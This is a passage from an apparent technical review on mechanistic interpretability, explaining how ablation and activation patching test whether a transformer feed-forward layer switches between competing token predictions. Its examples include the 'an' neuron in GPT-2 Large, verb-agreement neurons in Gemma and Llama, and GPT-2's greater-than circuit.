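| Constant layer | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Amplifier | +3, −3 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The constant layer doesn't respond to context, yet zero ablation changes the winner in both prompts. Mean ablation leaves the result unchanged, because the layer's average output equals its output in each prompt. Mean ablation is therefore the safer test of whether a layer switches. But the mean depends on the mix of prompts. With nine Italian prompts for every Japanese one, the two-neuron switch contributes +1.6 on average, and mean ablation would put coffee 2.6 ahead in every prompt.

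The last column is the most misleading. If the researcher exchanges the layer's outputs between the two prompts, the winner reverses with the amplifier just as it does with the switch, even though the amplifier didn't determine the winner in either prompt. Ablation distinguishes them, because each prompt keeps its winning token when the amplifier is removed. Testing the second condition, a change of winner, therefore requires both kinds of intervention.

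Resample ablation has the advantage that the model produces the replacement activations on some text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, favours it for this reason and warns that a model's failure on activations far from its usual ones is little evidence of how it works. The drawback is noise, because each replacement itself shifts the prediction toward some tokens, so one has to average over many replacements, drawn in equal numbers from both settings.

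### Copying the output from one prompt to another

Exchanging outputs is a form of activation patching, which needs three runs. The researcher runs the Kyoto prompt and stores the layer's output at " of", runs the Rome prompt normally, then runs the Rome prompt again with the stored output in place of the layer's own. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference between coffee and tea, the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

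$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Rome}}}{\Delta_{\text{Kyoto}} - \Delta_{\text{Rome}}}.$$

Suppose coffee leads tea by 3 logits in the Rome prompt and trails by 1 in the Kyoto prompt, and patching the layer's Kyoto output into the Rome prompt reduces coffee's lead to 1.4. The layer's share of the difference is (1.4 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.4, or 40%, and coffee remains ahead. If patching the Rome output into the Kyoto prompt raises coffee's lead by the same 1.6 logits, from −1 to +0.6, the share is again 40%, but coffee overtakes tea. The shares are equal because the patch shifts the lead by the same amount in both directions. The order changes only in the Kyoto prompt because tea's lead there was smaller than coffee's lead in the Rome prompt. A report should therefore give the share, the starting leads and the number of flips for each direction.

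The two directions can also give different shares. Suppose two layers each write that the story is set in Japan, and a later layer promotes tea if it receives this from either of them. Copying one layer's Kyoto output into the Rome prompt then makes tea the top prediction. Copying the same layer's Rome output into the Kyoto prompt changes nothing, because the other layer still supplies the information. Lincroft and colleagues tell beginners that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. With two redundant layers, the information was also encoded in the patched layer, and patching both layers together tests for this.

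As Barez and colleagues point out, the share becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, and it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. If coffee leads by 0.3 in one prompt and 0.2 in the other, a patch that lowers the lead by 0.5 has "recovered" 500%. Excluding pairs with a small difference prevents the most extreme values, provided the researcher sets the cutoff before looking at the patches. It also helps to check which formula a paper uses, because some divide by the original lead alone. On that scale, the patch that reduced coffee's lead from 3 to 1.4 scores 53%.

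None of this tests the third condition, that the layer computes its preference from the context. Copying an output shows only the effect of that output, not how the layer produced it. Testing the third condition requires changing the layer's *input* in two separate ways. The first is to add a multiple of the coffee-minus-tea direction to what the layer reads, without changing the residual stream itself. The second is to replace the information about the setting while holding the incoming lead fixed. The layer is an amplifier if its contribution follows the lead, and a switch if it follows the setting. The second change requires knowing which direction in the input represents the setting, and an imperfect guess may alter the incoming lead as well.

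### From the layer to its neurons

A layer's output is a sum over neurons, so the same tests work on individual neurons. This kind of patching helped researchers find the neuron in GPT-2 that promotes " an". To test a proposed switch, researchers can look for neurons whose activations change between the two settings and whose output vectors promote one of the two tokens over the other.

Choosing the neurons with the largest measured effects tends to overstate those effects. Even if none of 3,072 neurons had a real effect, noise alone would put the highest measurement about three and a half standard deviations above zero. Choosing the neurons on one set of prompts and reporting their effects on another avoids this bias.

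To judge an effect, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen components with an equal number of random ones in two tests, one that removes the components and one that keeps only them and replaces everything else. Ten random neurons would be a poor control, though, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt.

A stricter comparison uses a matched set of neurons that are about as active as the chosen ones and have output vectors of similar length, so patching them disturbs the residual stream by a similar amount. If patching the matched set changes the winner about as often, the chosen neurons are not specific to coffee and tea. Measuring the effect on unrelated pairs of tokens is another way to check for this specificity.

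A few large effects can also misrepresent the whole layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ranked neurons by how much each compensated for a missing attention head. The top neurons' effects could add up to more than the total, because many smaller effects pointed the other way. The top neurons also changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A test should therefore compare the chosen neurons' summed contribution with the full layer's on each prompt.

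### Looking for a threshold

Many descriptions of switches imply a threshold, though a switch need not have one. To look for a threshold, a researcher can move the layer's input from its value in the Rome prompt to its value in the Kyoto prompt in, say, twenty equal steps, and plot the layer's contribution to the logit difference at each step. The contribution would change sign for both the two-neuron switch and the linear layer, but the switch would give a flat line, a slope and another flat line, while the linear layer would give a straight line.

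The closest experiment to this on real layers concerns a different question. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi), a layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. "Layer" here means attention and feed-forward together. They multiplied one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and measured the direction of the next layer's output. The opposition grew almost linearly with the factor, without a jump. This is some evidence against thresholds in how a layer responds to the strength of the previous layer's output, but a measure that covers all directions at once could easily miss a threshold for one pair of tokens.

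All such experiments share the weakness of using artificial inputs. A vector halfway between the Rome and Kyoto inputs may not correspond to any text, and a layer may respond to it in ways it never does in normal use. Patrawala and colleagues give this caveat about their own extreme factors. Experimenters can reduce the problem by writing prompts with graded cues, such as a Japanese café in Milan, and checking whether the layer's contributions on those prompts lie near the same curve. For single neurons, the equivalent precaution is to stay within the range of activations that ordinary text produces.

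### What later layers do to the result

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer changed the prediction less than the layer's direct contribution suggested, even though removal also deprives later layers of their input. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, replacing each layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the same token. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering that token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

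Rushing and Nanda looked for the same self-repair in ordinary text and with smaller interventions, removing single attention heads. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many late heads of several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, so adding back a standard percentage can't correct an ablation result. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. Both sets of figures are several years old and mostly concern attention, so we can conclude from them that self-repair can hide a feed-forward layer's role, but not how much of it.

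Erasure and backup can produce the same direct contribution and the same ablation effect. In erasure, a layer adds 1 to the logit difference and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first layer also removes that response, so the difference falls by only 0.3. In backup, the later layer normally adds nothing but adds 0.7 when the first layer is missing. The direct contribution is again 1 and the effect of removal again 0.3. However, the first layer's net influence on the undisturbed prediction is 0.3 under erasure and 1 under backup. Distinguishing the two cases requires recording the later layer's contribution before and after the ablation, since it goes from −0.7 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 0.7 under backup.

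When a layer's direct contribution points to a switch but ablation leaves the winner unchanged, the first thing to check is whether later layers erase that contribution or act as a backup when the layer is removed. If they erase it, the layer doesn't decide the outcome. If they act as a backup, the layer determines the winner in the undisturbed run, but the model can produce the same winner without it. In that case, removing the layer and its backup together should change the winner, and removing the layer while holding later layers at their undisturbed values should reproduce its direct effect.

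Normalisation can look like self-repair even in the last layer, where nothing remains to do the repairing. Removing an output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then, leaving constant offsets aside,

$$\text{new logit} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{old logit} + \Delta\text{direct contribution}\big).$$

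Removing a component that contributed 0.2 to a token's logit of 15 leaves 14.8. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.8, or about 15.1, so the logit rises even though the component supported the token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head contributes most, and they treat the number as a rough guide.

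Rescaling distorts logit differences much less. With a lead of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the same ablation gives 1.02 × 2.8, or about 2.86, close to the 2.8 expected without rescaling. Rescaling also cannot change which token wins, because the ratio is always positive. Holding the scaling factor at its value from the unablated run removes the remaining distortion. Zero ablation is again the riskiest choice. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the scaling factor on every token tested, while resample ablation did so on about 91% of tokens.

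### Patching a direction inside the layer

Researchers often test what an MLP layer represents by patching one direction in the space of its hidden activations, rather than its whole output or a single neuron. In GPT-2 Small, this space has 3,072 dimensions and the layer's output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect downstream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these dimensions can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason.

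Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input $x$, the hidden units take the values $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

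Now we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. This happens because the patch takes the difference between the two runs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and adds part of it to the second unit, which is normally silent. The second unit affects the output only while the patch is in place, so the result doesn't show that this direction carried the input in the unpatched network.

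They then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something to the other, so that the model should predict " Mary". They used an automatic search to find a direction, within one feed-forward layer's activations, that represents which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the lead of the correct name by 46.7% on sentences with new names and wording, but by only 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching all of the layer's activations increased the lead by 8%. Patching a direction in the residual stream just after this layer reduced the lead by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. The most damaging result came from a control, in which they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's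 weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop the search method, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that a direction the model really uses can also overlap with dimensions that have no effect, so removing the overlap may lead researchers to reject a good explanation. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

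The demonstration is weaker than it looks because it uses the shortened vector without restoring it to unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe the check as patching along the direction that the remaining part spans. This moves the output all the way to 5, even for the misleading direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects it. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this toy network. It can be more informative in a real layer with 768 outputs, where more than one direction affects the output.

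The objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of predictions. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything, because they have seen figures of around 85% in other work. They also note that if a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has halved that name's lead without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would change the prediction. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that it would probably fail on any other pair.

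The two groups disagree about terminology but agree about the layer. In their own runs, Wu and colleagues found that the feed-forward activations held almost no information about the order of the names. A test of a switching claim should therefore start by patching the layer's whole output. If that has no effect, but patching one direction inside the layer changes the winning prediction, the change is weak evidence about what the layer does in normal use. The same applies to single neurons, since each is also one direction. If two neurons normally cancel each other, patching only one produces an effect that the layer never has on its own.

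### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A proposed switch could pass every test so far, and an incompatible explanation could still fit the same evidence. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) cite a 2025 study by Méloux and others for the general point that mechanistic explanations are not unique. They also work out when patching one component at a time can fail to distinguish between two explanations.

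Let $b$ measure how far the output of the layer under test has moved from its value in the Rome prompt (0) to its value in the Kyoto prompt (1), and let $a$ measure the same for some earlier layer. Suppose that patching the earlier layer alone moves $b$ to half of $a$. Here are two explanations of coffee's lead:

$$L_1 = 2.5 - a - 2b, \qquad L_2 = 2.5 - a - 2b + 4a\,(b - 0.5a).$$

With no patch, both explanations give 2.5. Patching the earlier layer sets $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.5, while patching the later layer sets $b$ to 1 and leaves $a$ at 0. Both explanations give 0.5 in each case. Partial patches don't help, because the extra term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or $b$ is half of $a$. If we patch both layers, however, the first explanation gives −0.5 and the second +1.5, so they predict different winners. The later layer's effect also differs, since a higher $b$ always favours tea in $L_1$,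 but in $L_2$ it favours tea when $a$ is 0 and coffee when $a$ is 1.

The number of such hidden terms grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues show that if the connections are linear and explanations can include terms up to the third degree, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of explanations for two components, and 71.4% for five. Real connections are less regular, which makes the hidden terms easier to detect. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, a term of this kind was never completely invisible to single patches. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the connection would tend to hide was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components. Competing explanations are therefore usually hard to separate with single patches and much easier to separate with joint ones.

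The direct test is to measure the later component's effect twice, once with the earlier component undisturbed and once after changing it. In the example, moving $b$ from 0 to 1 lowers coffee's lead by 2 at $a = 0$ under both explanations. At $a = 1$, it lowers the lead by 2 under $L_1$ and raises it by 2 under $L_2$. Kadu and colleagues ran this test on two connected attention heads that help GPT-2 Small choose between names. The later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also met the size limits they had set in advance. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved. They tested only attention outputs, so it is still unknown how often a feed-forward layer's push towards one token depends on what an earlier layer has done.

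## Does one layer decide between "a" and "an", or between singular and plural?

English grammar provides some of the cleanest tests of whether a layer switches between predictions, because two forms compete and the context determines which is correct. The article is "an" before "apple" and "a" before "lemon". A noun is singular after "this" and plural after "these", and a verb agrees in number with its subject. Minimal pairs are therefore easy to write, and each form is often a single token.

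### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

GPT-2 has to choose between " a" and " an" before it has produced the noun that determines the choice. In 2023, two researchers at a 48-hour hackathon tried to find out how it does this. They first struggled to find a prompt for which the model would predict " an". They gave up on the smallest GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35, and 5,120 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Even then, they had to begin the prompt with a sentence that contained an article: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear." When the prompt continued with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, other continuations, such as " up", were more likely. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made " a" more likely than " an", which completed the minimal pair.

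They began by applying the logit lens to the apple prompt. Over roughly the first 30 layers, the logit difference between " a" and " an" shifted towards " a". They guessed that these layers mostly predict that an article comes next, which favours " a" because it is more common. After feed-forward layer 31, the difference jumped towards " an".

Next, they ran the lemon prompt and copied in outputs from the apple run, one layer at a time. Two feed-forward layers stood out. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31's output recovered 49% of the logit difference between the two prompts. The attention results suggested that information about the apple reaches the last position at layer 26.

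When they patched the neurons of layer 31 individually, neuron 892 recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer did. The other 5,119 neurons must therefore have almost no combined effect, although some of them may have large effects that cancel out. Neuron 892 has its effect because the dot product of its output vector with the vector for " an" is far larger than with almost any other token's vector, so when the neuron is active, it adds something close to the " an" direction to the residual stream.

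To test whether this held beyond one pair of prompts, the researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy, perhaps because other neurons promote " an" too. The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, but the model ranked it first only about 1,500 times.

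A reader of the results asked where the other 1.1 logits came from if layer 31 contributed about 1.5, as the logit lens graph seemed to show, and the neuron only about 0.4. The researchers replied that the graphs had different scales. The 1.5 is measured in logits, whereas the patching graphs show shares of the gap between the two prompts, and on that scale the neuron's 50% matches the layer's 49%. They were less sure why patching the layer recovers only half of the gap when the layer appears to account for all of it in the logit lens graph. They suggested that a later layer, such as 33, may add to " a" in the lemon run and continue to do so after the patch.

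The reply resolves the apparent mismatch, but both numbers are compatible with either sign for the layer's contribution in the lemon prompt. Suppose the layer adds 1.5 logits to the lead of " an" in the apple prompt. If it adds 0.5 in the lemon prompt, copying the output across moves the lead by 1 logit, half of a 2-logit gap. If it subtracts 0.5 in the lemon prompt, the patch moves the lead by 2 logits, half of a 4-logit gap. The patch recovers 50% in both cases, but the layer's contribution changes sign between prompts only in the second case.

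### A switch or a one-way push?

Because GPT-2's neurons are ungated, neuron 892 can promote " an" but can hardly favour " a". The layer's contribution could therefore change sign only if the other neurons and the constant term together favoured " a". Patching the other neurons makes almost no difference, so this combined effect would have to be about the same after "apple" as after "lemon". A constant effect that neuron 892 sometimes outweighs would be enough for a switch, but the patching results can't show whether it exists.

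The evidence that the layer changes the winner is somewhat better. In the apple prompt, the logit lens shows " an" overtaking " a" at layer 31. But recovering 49% of the gap changes the winner in the lemon prompt only if " a" leads there by less than that. The larger sample of text shows only a correlation, so the neuron may be most active where " an" would have won anyway.

When another reader asked what activates the neuron, the researchers reported that its input weights also point towards " an", though less strongly than its output weights. They concluded that it is at least partly a signal booster. The layer can strengthen a signal for " an" that its input already contains and still change which token is ahead. In the apple prompt, " a" seems to have been ahead before layer 31, so a neuron that simply amplified the leading prediction would have strengthened " a". A neuron that detects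 the " an" direction can become active even if the stream points a little more strongly to " a", as long as it also points fairly strongly to " an", and can then put " an" in front.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied how neurons that each promote a particular token become active in the last layers of GPT-2 Large. For every attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer), they took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They found that some heads activate a neuron only in certain phrases. For example, one head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". This suggests that attention has already separated the two uses of "as" before the feed-forward layer acts.

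Neo and colleagues tested how reliable such descriptions are. They had GPT-4 describe when each head is active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, while guessing would give about 0.5. A few heads have a clear trigger, but most descriptions had little predictive value.

### A default article in newer models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the same choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by " an" and then " accountant". All five models predicted " a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models never predicted " an", and only the largest did so in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

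To find out what drives the choice, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with features that are easier to interpret than neurons. In the largest model, features that represent the word "accountant" are already active at " is", before the article. These features activate others that promote " an". The researchers call the first group planning features because they represent a word that comes later in the text.

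They then set the activations of the planning features to zero. This made the correct article less probable when it was " an", but had little effect when it was " a". In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the activations by five strongly raised the probability of " an" where it was correct, but did almost nothing for " a". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the predictions.

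In these models, the upcoming noun seems to matter mainly when it calls for " an", as "accountant" does. A symmetrical switch would also push towards " a" before a noun like "biologist". The simplest reading is that " a" is the default and a push towards " an" sometimes overrides it. This fits the one-way neuron in GPT-2 Large, though the models and methods differ.

The Qwen-3 results also suggest that the choice takes more than one layer. In a further experiment, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the planning features but froze all the others, so that the planning features could only affect the prediction directly. The effect was much weaker, and it hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features. Since features in the same layer cannot activate each other, at least two feed-forward layers are involved, one that represents the noun and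 a later one that promotes the article.

An example with verbs comes from the same models. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next token should be " is", because one dog remains. Some of the smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Evidently, having the relevant information somewhere in the model is not enough to select the right verb.

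### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

The two GPT-2 Small neurons that Ferrando and colleagues found for singular and plural nouns are numbered 383 and 3038. After "William described this", for example, neuron 383 raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The study's text lists this neuron in layer 10, but the figure caption lists both neurons in layer 11, probably because layers are numbered from 0 in the text and from 1 in the caption. The caption also lists a third neuron, number 2187, in layer 12, and a 12-layer model has a layer 12 only if the numbering starts at 1. On this reading, neurons 383 and 3038 are in the second-to-last layer, and neuron 2187, which promotes singular verbs after singular subjects, is in the last.

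As in the toy layers, two one-way neurons can together let a layer push both ways. Suppose neuron 383 adds 1.5 logits to the singular noun's lead after "this" and nothing after "these", while neuron 3038 does nothing after "this" and subtracts 1.5 after "these". If the rest of the layer adds nothing, the layer contributes +1.5 after "this" and −1.5 after "these", so it changes direction even though neither neuron does.

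However, the layer also has 3,070 other neurons and a constant term. If these together favour the singular by 2 logits in both contexts, the layer contributes +3.5 after "this" and +0.5 after "these". It then favours the singular noun in both contexts, and the two neurons change only how strongly. Finding a pair of opposing neurons is therefore not enough to show that the layer's contribution changes sign.

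Averages over a set of sentences can hide this problem. Researchers often measure how much a component favours the *correct* token over the incorrect one, so the singular counts as correct after "this" and the plural after "these". If $m_{\text{this}}$ and $m_{\text{these}}$ are the layer's contributions to the singular's lead, the average over equal numbers of both kinds of sentence is

$$\frac{m_{\text{this}} - m_{\text{these}}}{2}.$$

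This gives (1.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.5 in the first example and (3.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.5 in the second. Any constant preference cancels out, so a layer that always favours singular nouns can look just as helpful for agreement as one that switches.

The GPT-2 Small study therefore identifies a plausible trigger, the determiner, and components that could form a switch. The determiner is much less specific than a preference for "movie" over "movies", so the layer would have to compute some of that preference itself. It is still unknown whether the layer as a whole changes sign.

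### One gated neuron for two verb forms

In a gated layer, a single neuron can perform both roles. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found such a neuron in Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. They used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. The competing tokens are forms of the same verb, such as " has" and " have".

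Most of the direct contribution to the logit difference comes from feed-forward layers 13 to 16, counting from 0, and layer 13 contributes the most. Within layer 13, neuron 2069 has the largest effect. A positive activation promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" and suppresses singular forms such as "is", "has" and "was", while a negative activation does the reverse. The division is imperfect, because negative activations also promote some plural verbs in other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano" ("they seem").

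The sign seems to come from one attention head in the same layer, which acts just before the feed-forward part. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the dot product of the head's output with the weights of the neuron's linear part was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The neuron's activation also depends on its gate and on the rest of the residual stream, but the sign of the dot product matches the verb forms that the neuron promotes.

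They also tested this number signal by changing it. Across the English sentences, the head's outputs varied most along a single direction, which separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the plural verb more likely than the singular, and subtracting it in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. The other top predictions stayed mostly the same. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure reversed which verb form was more likely when the subject was plural, but only narrowed the gap when it was singular.

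Of the neurons in this section, 2069 has the strongest evidence for a contribution that changes sign with context. The evidence for what triggers it is also good, since a direction found in English sentences had the predicted effect in Spanish. The evidence that its layer determines the choice of verb is weaker. Changing the head's output affects the feed-forward layers from 13 onwards, and several of these contribute to the choice of verb, so the reversals cannot be attributed to layer 13 alone. Patching the feed-forward layers one at a time showed a large effect for layer 13, but the effect was measured by the average logit difference, which doesn't show how many verbs changed. A better test would be to exchange or remove only this layer's feed-forward output and count how many predictions change.

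It is also unclear how much of the choice happens in layer 13. Its input already encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The layer does more than repeat this information, because it turns it into a preference between " is" and " are", or between " has" and " have". But the attention layers at 13 and 17 also contribute directly to the logit difference, so the correct verb may already have a lead when the feed-forward part of layer 13 acts, and neuron 2069 may partly be increasing that lead.

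Other neurons in the same model push predictions in only one direction. In Gemma 2B's last layer, the gate of neuron 1138 opens for plural subjects and stays closed for singular ones. When the gate is open, the linear part is negative and the neuron promotes plural verbs in languages such as Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. So even in a gated layer, we have to check each neuron to find out whether it pushes in one direction or both.

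Attention heads seem to play a similar part in many other models. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched heads in models from five families, using 29 languages and a fixed prompt designed to elicit a verb form after a pronoun. Each model relied on similar heads for languages that mark person and number on the verb. The heads it used for English were more like these when the expected verb was in the third person singular, the only form that most English verbs mark in the present tense. These results support the first half of the Gemma account, in which attention carries the subject's number to the position just before the verb. Because the study patched only attention heads, it does not show whether one feed-forward layer then determines the verb form.

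### Two hundred neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence on feed-forward neurons and verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for the choice of verb in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Their prompts ranged from "The parents", which should be followed by "are", to harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the nearest noun is also plural, and "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun has the wrong number.

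For each neuron, they estimated how much the change in its activation between paired singular and plural sentences affects the logit difference between the two verb forms. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranking ones on 40 others. In one test, they kept the chosen set $C$ intact and replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages. If $m(C)$ is the correct verb's mean lead in this condition, $m(M)$ its lead in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ its lead when all neurons have average activations, the set's faithfulness is

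$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 logits in the intact model and by 0.5 when all neurons have average activations. A set that preserves a lead of 3.8 logits then has a faithfulness of 3.3 / 3.5, or about 0.94. The second test replaces the activations of the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. If the set contains everything important, the same formula should give a value close to 0.

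About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two neurons. The researchers also found small circuits in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. So a very small share of the neurons can account for most of the feed-forward contribution to agreement, which gives some support to the idea of a switch.

The neurons are spread over several layers, however. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues found that the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and tend to respond to the number of the noun. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, most of the highest-scoring neurons are in the last few layers. The top neuron is in layer 30 and has an estimated effect of about 0.5 logits. The top five are in layers 29, 30 and 31, and the top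 ten are spread over six layers.

Their functions are also less clear-cut than neuron 2069's in Gemma. The neuron in layer 30 responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns, most of them singular. It would be hard to guess from these words alone that the neuron helps choose between "has" and "have". A search for neurons that clearly separate singular from plural words could therefore miss some of the most important ones.

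This evidence suggests that several layers contribute to Llama's choice of verb, with a large share of the effect coming near the end. Layer 30 could still be a switch that reverses the ranking of the two verbs in many sentences, even though other layers help to build the lead. Faithfulness can't show whether it is, because it measures how well a set of neurons preserves the correct verb's average lead. It doesn't distinguish a neuron whose effect changes sign from one that only has a stronger effect in one context. Testing whether layer 30 is a switch would require the same tests on its whole output as for layer 13 in Gemma, with separate results for singular and plural subjects.

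## Can the context that changes the layer's output be identified?

The context that changes a layer's output is easy to describe for grammatical number, which has only two cases, but harder to describe for years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a two-digit token above 32. If the war began in 1756, the token should be above 56. The tokens that a layer has to promote depend on the start year, so anyone who claims to know what the layer responds to has to predict its output for nearly a hundred start years.

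### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran the model on 10,000 prompts of this kind. They added up the probabilities of the end years after the start year and subtracted those of the remaining years. The result averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure without using the start year, so they also compared the probabilities of the years just after and just before the start year. The later year was 6 percentage points more probable on average, a difference that a constant answer could hardly produce.

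To find the components responsible, they changed the start year to 01 for one component at a time, and only along chosen routes to the output. Nearly every year is later than 1701, so a component that depends on the start year then promotes years that are too early. At the last position, feed-forward layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) and one attention head had the largest direct effects. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 supply the start year by writing it into the residual stream. Out of the whole vocabulary, the token they promote most is the start year.

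That is a wrong answer, so the feed-forward layers here do more than amplify what the heads promote. When the heads write "32", layers 9 and 10 promote the years above 32, and layer 11 promotes roughly the first fifty of those years. Layer 8 works mainly through later layers. Changing the start year in its direct contribution lowered the model's performance by 14%, while changing it on the routes through later layers lowered performance by 39%. The corresponding drops were 28% and 32% for layer 9, and 56% and 16% for layer 10.

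A layer can apply the greater-than rule without switching between two given tokens. With the end years 25 and 75, for example, the rule never favours 25 over 75, because whenever 25 is late enough, 75 is too. A layer that applied only this rule would favour 75 after 1732 and neither after 1710, like the one-sided layer in the earlier toy example. But if layer 11 promotes roughly the fifty years after the start year, it favours 25 over 75 after 1710 and 75 over 25 after 1732. Its contribution to this pair therefore probably changes sign, although Hanna and colleagues did not measure pairs.

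Most of layer 10's 3,072 neurons hardly matter to the task. No single neuron computes greater-than, because each one only scales a fixed output, while the correct set of years changes from prompt to prompt. The contributions of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of the rule, and including more neurons makes it more precise.

The start year is part of the trigger, but the rest of the trigger is broader than the rule. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit accounted for 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts in which a war "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on prompts about the price range of a luxury good. The circuit was also active when the prompt called for an earlier year. Given a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still promoted later years. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", however, the model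 used different components and always repeated the start year. Something like "the text gives one end of a range and breaks off before the other" therefore describes the trigger better than "the text calls for a larger number", though nobody has tested that wording on new prompts.

It is also unclear which property of the residual stream carries the start year to these layers, even though we can identify the year as the trigger in the text with some confidence. Removing the two dimensions in which the layers' input vectors lie in order of start year changed little, although that order looks like the obvious signal for a comparison. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

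### Replacing layers with sparse features

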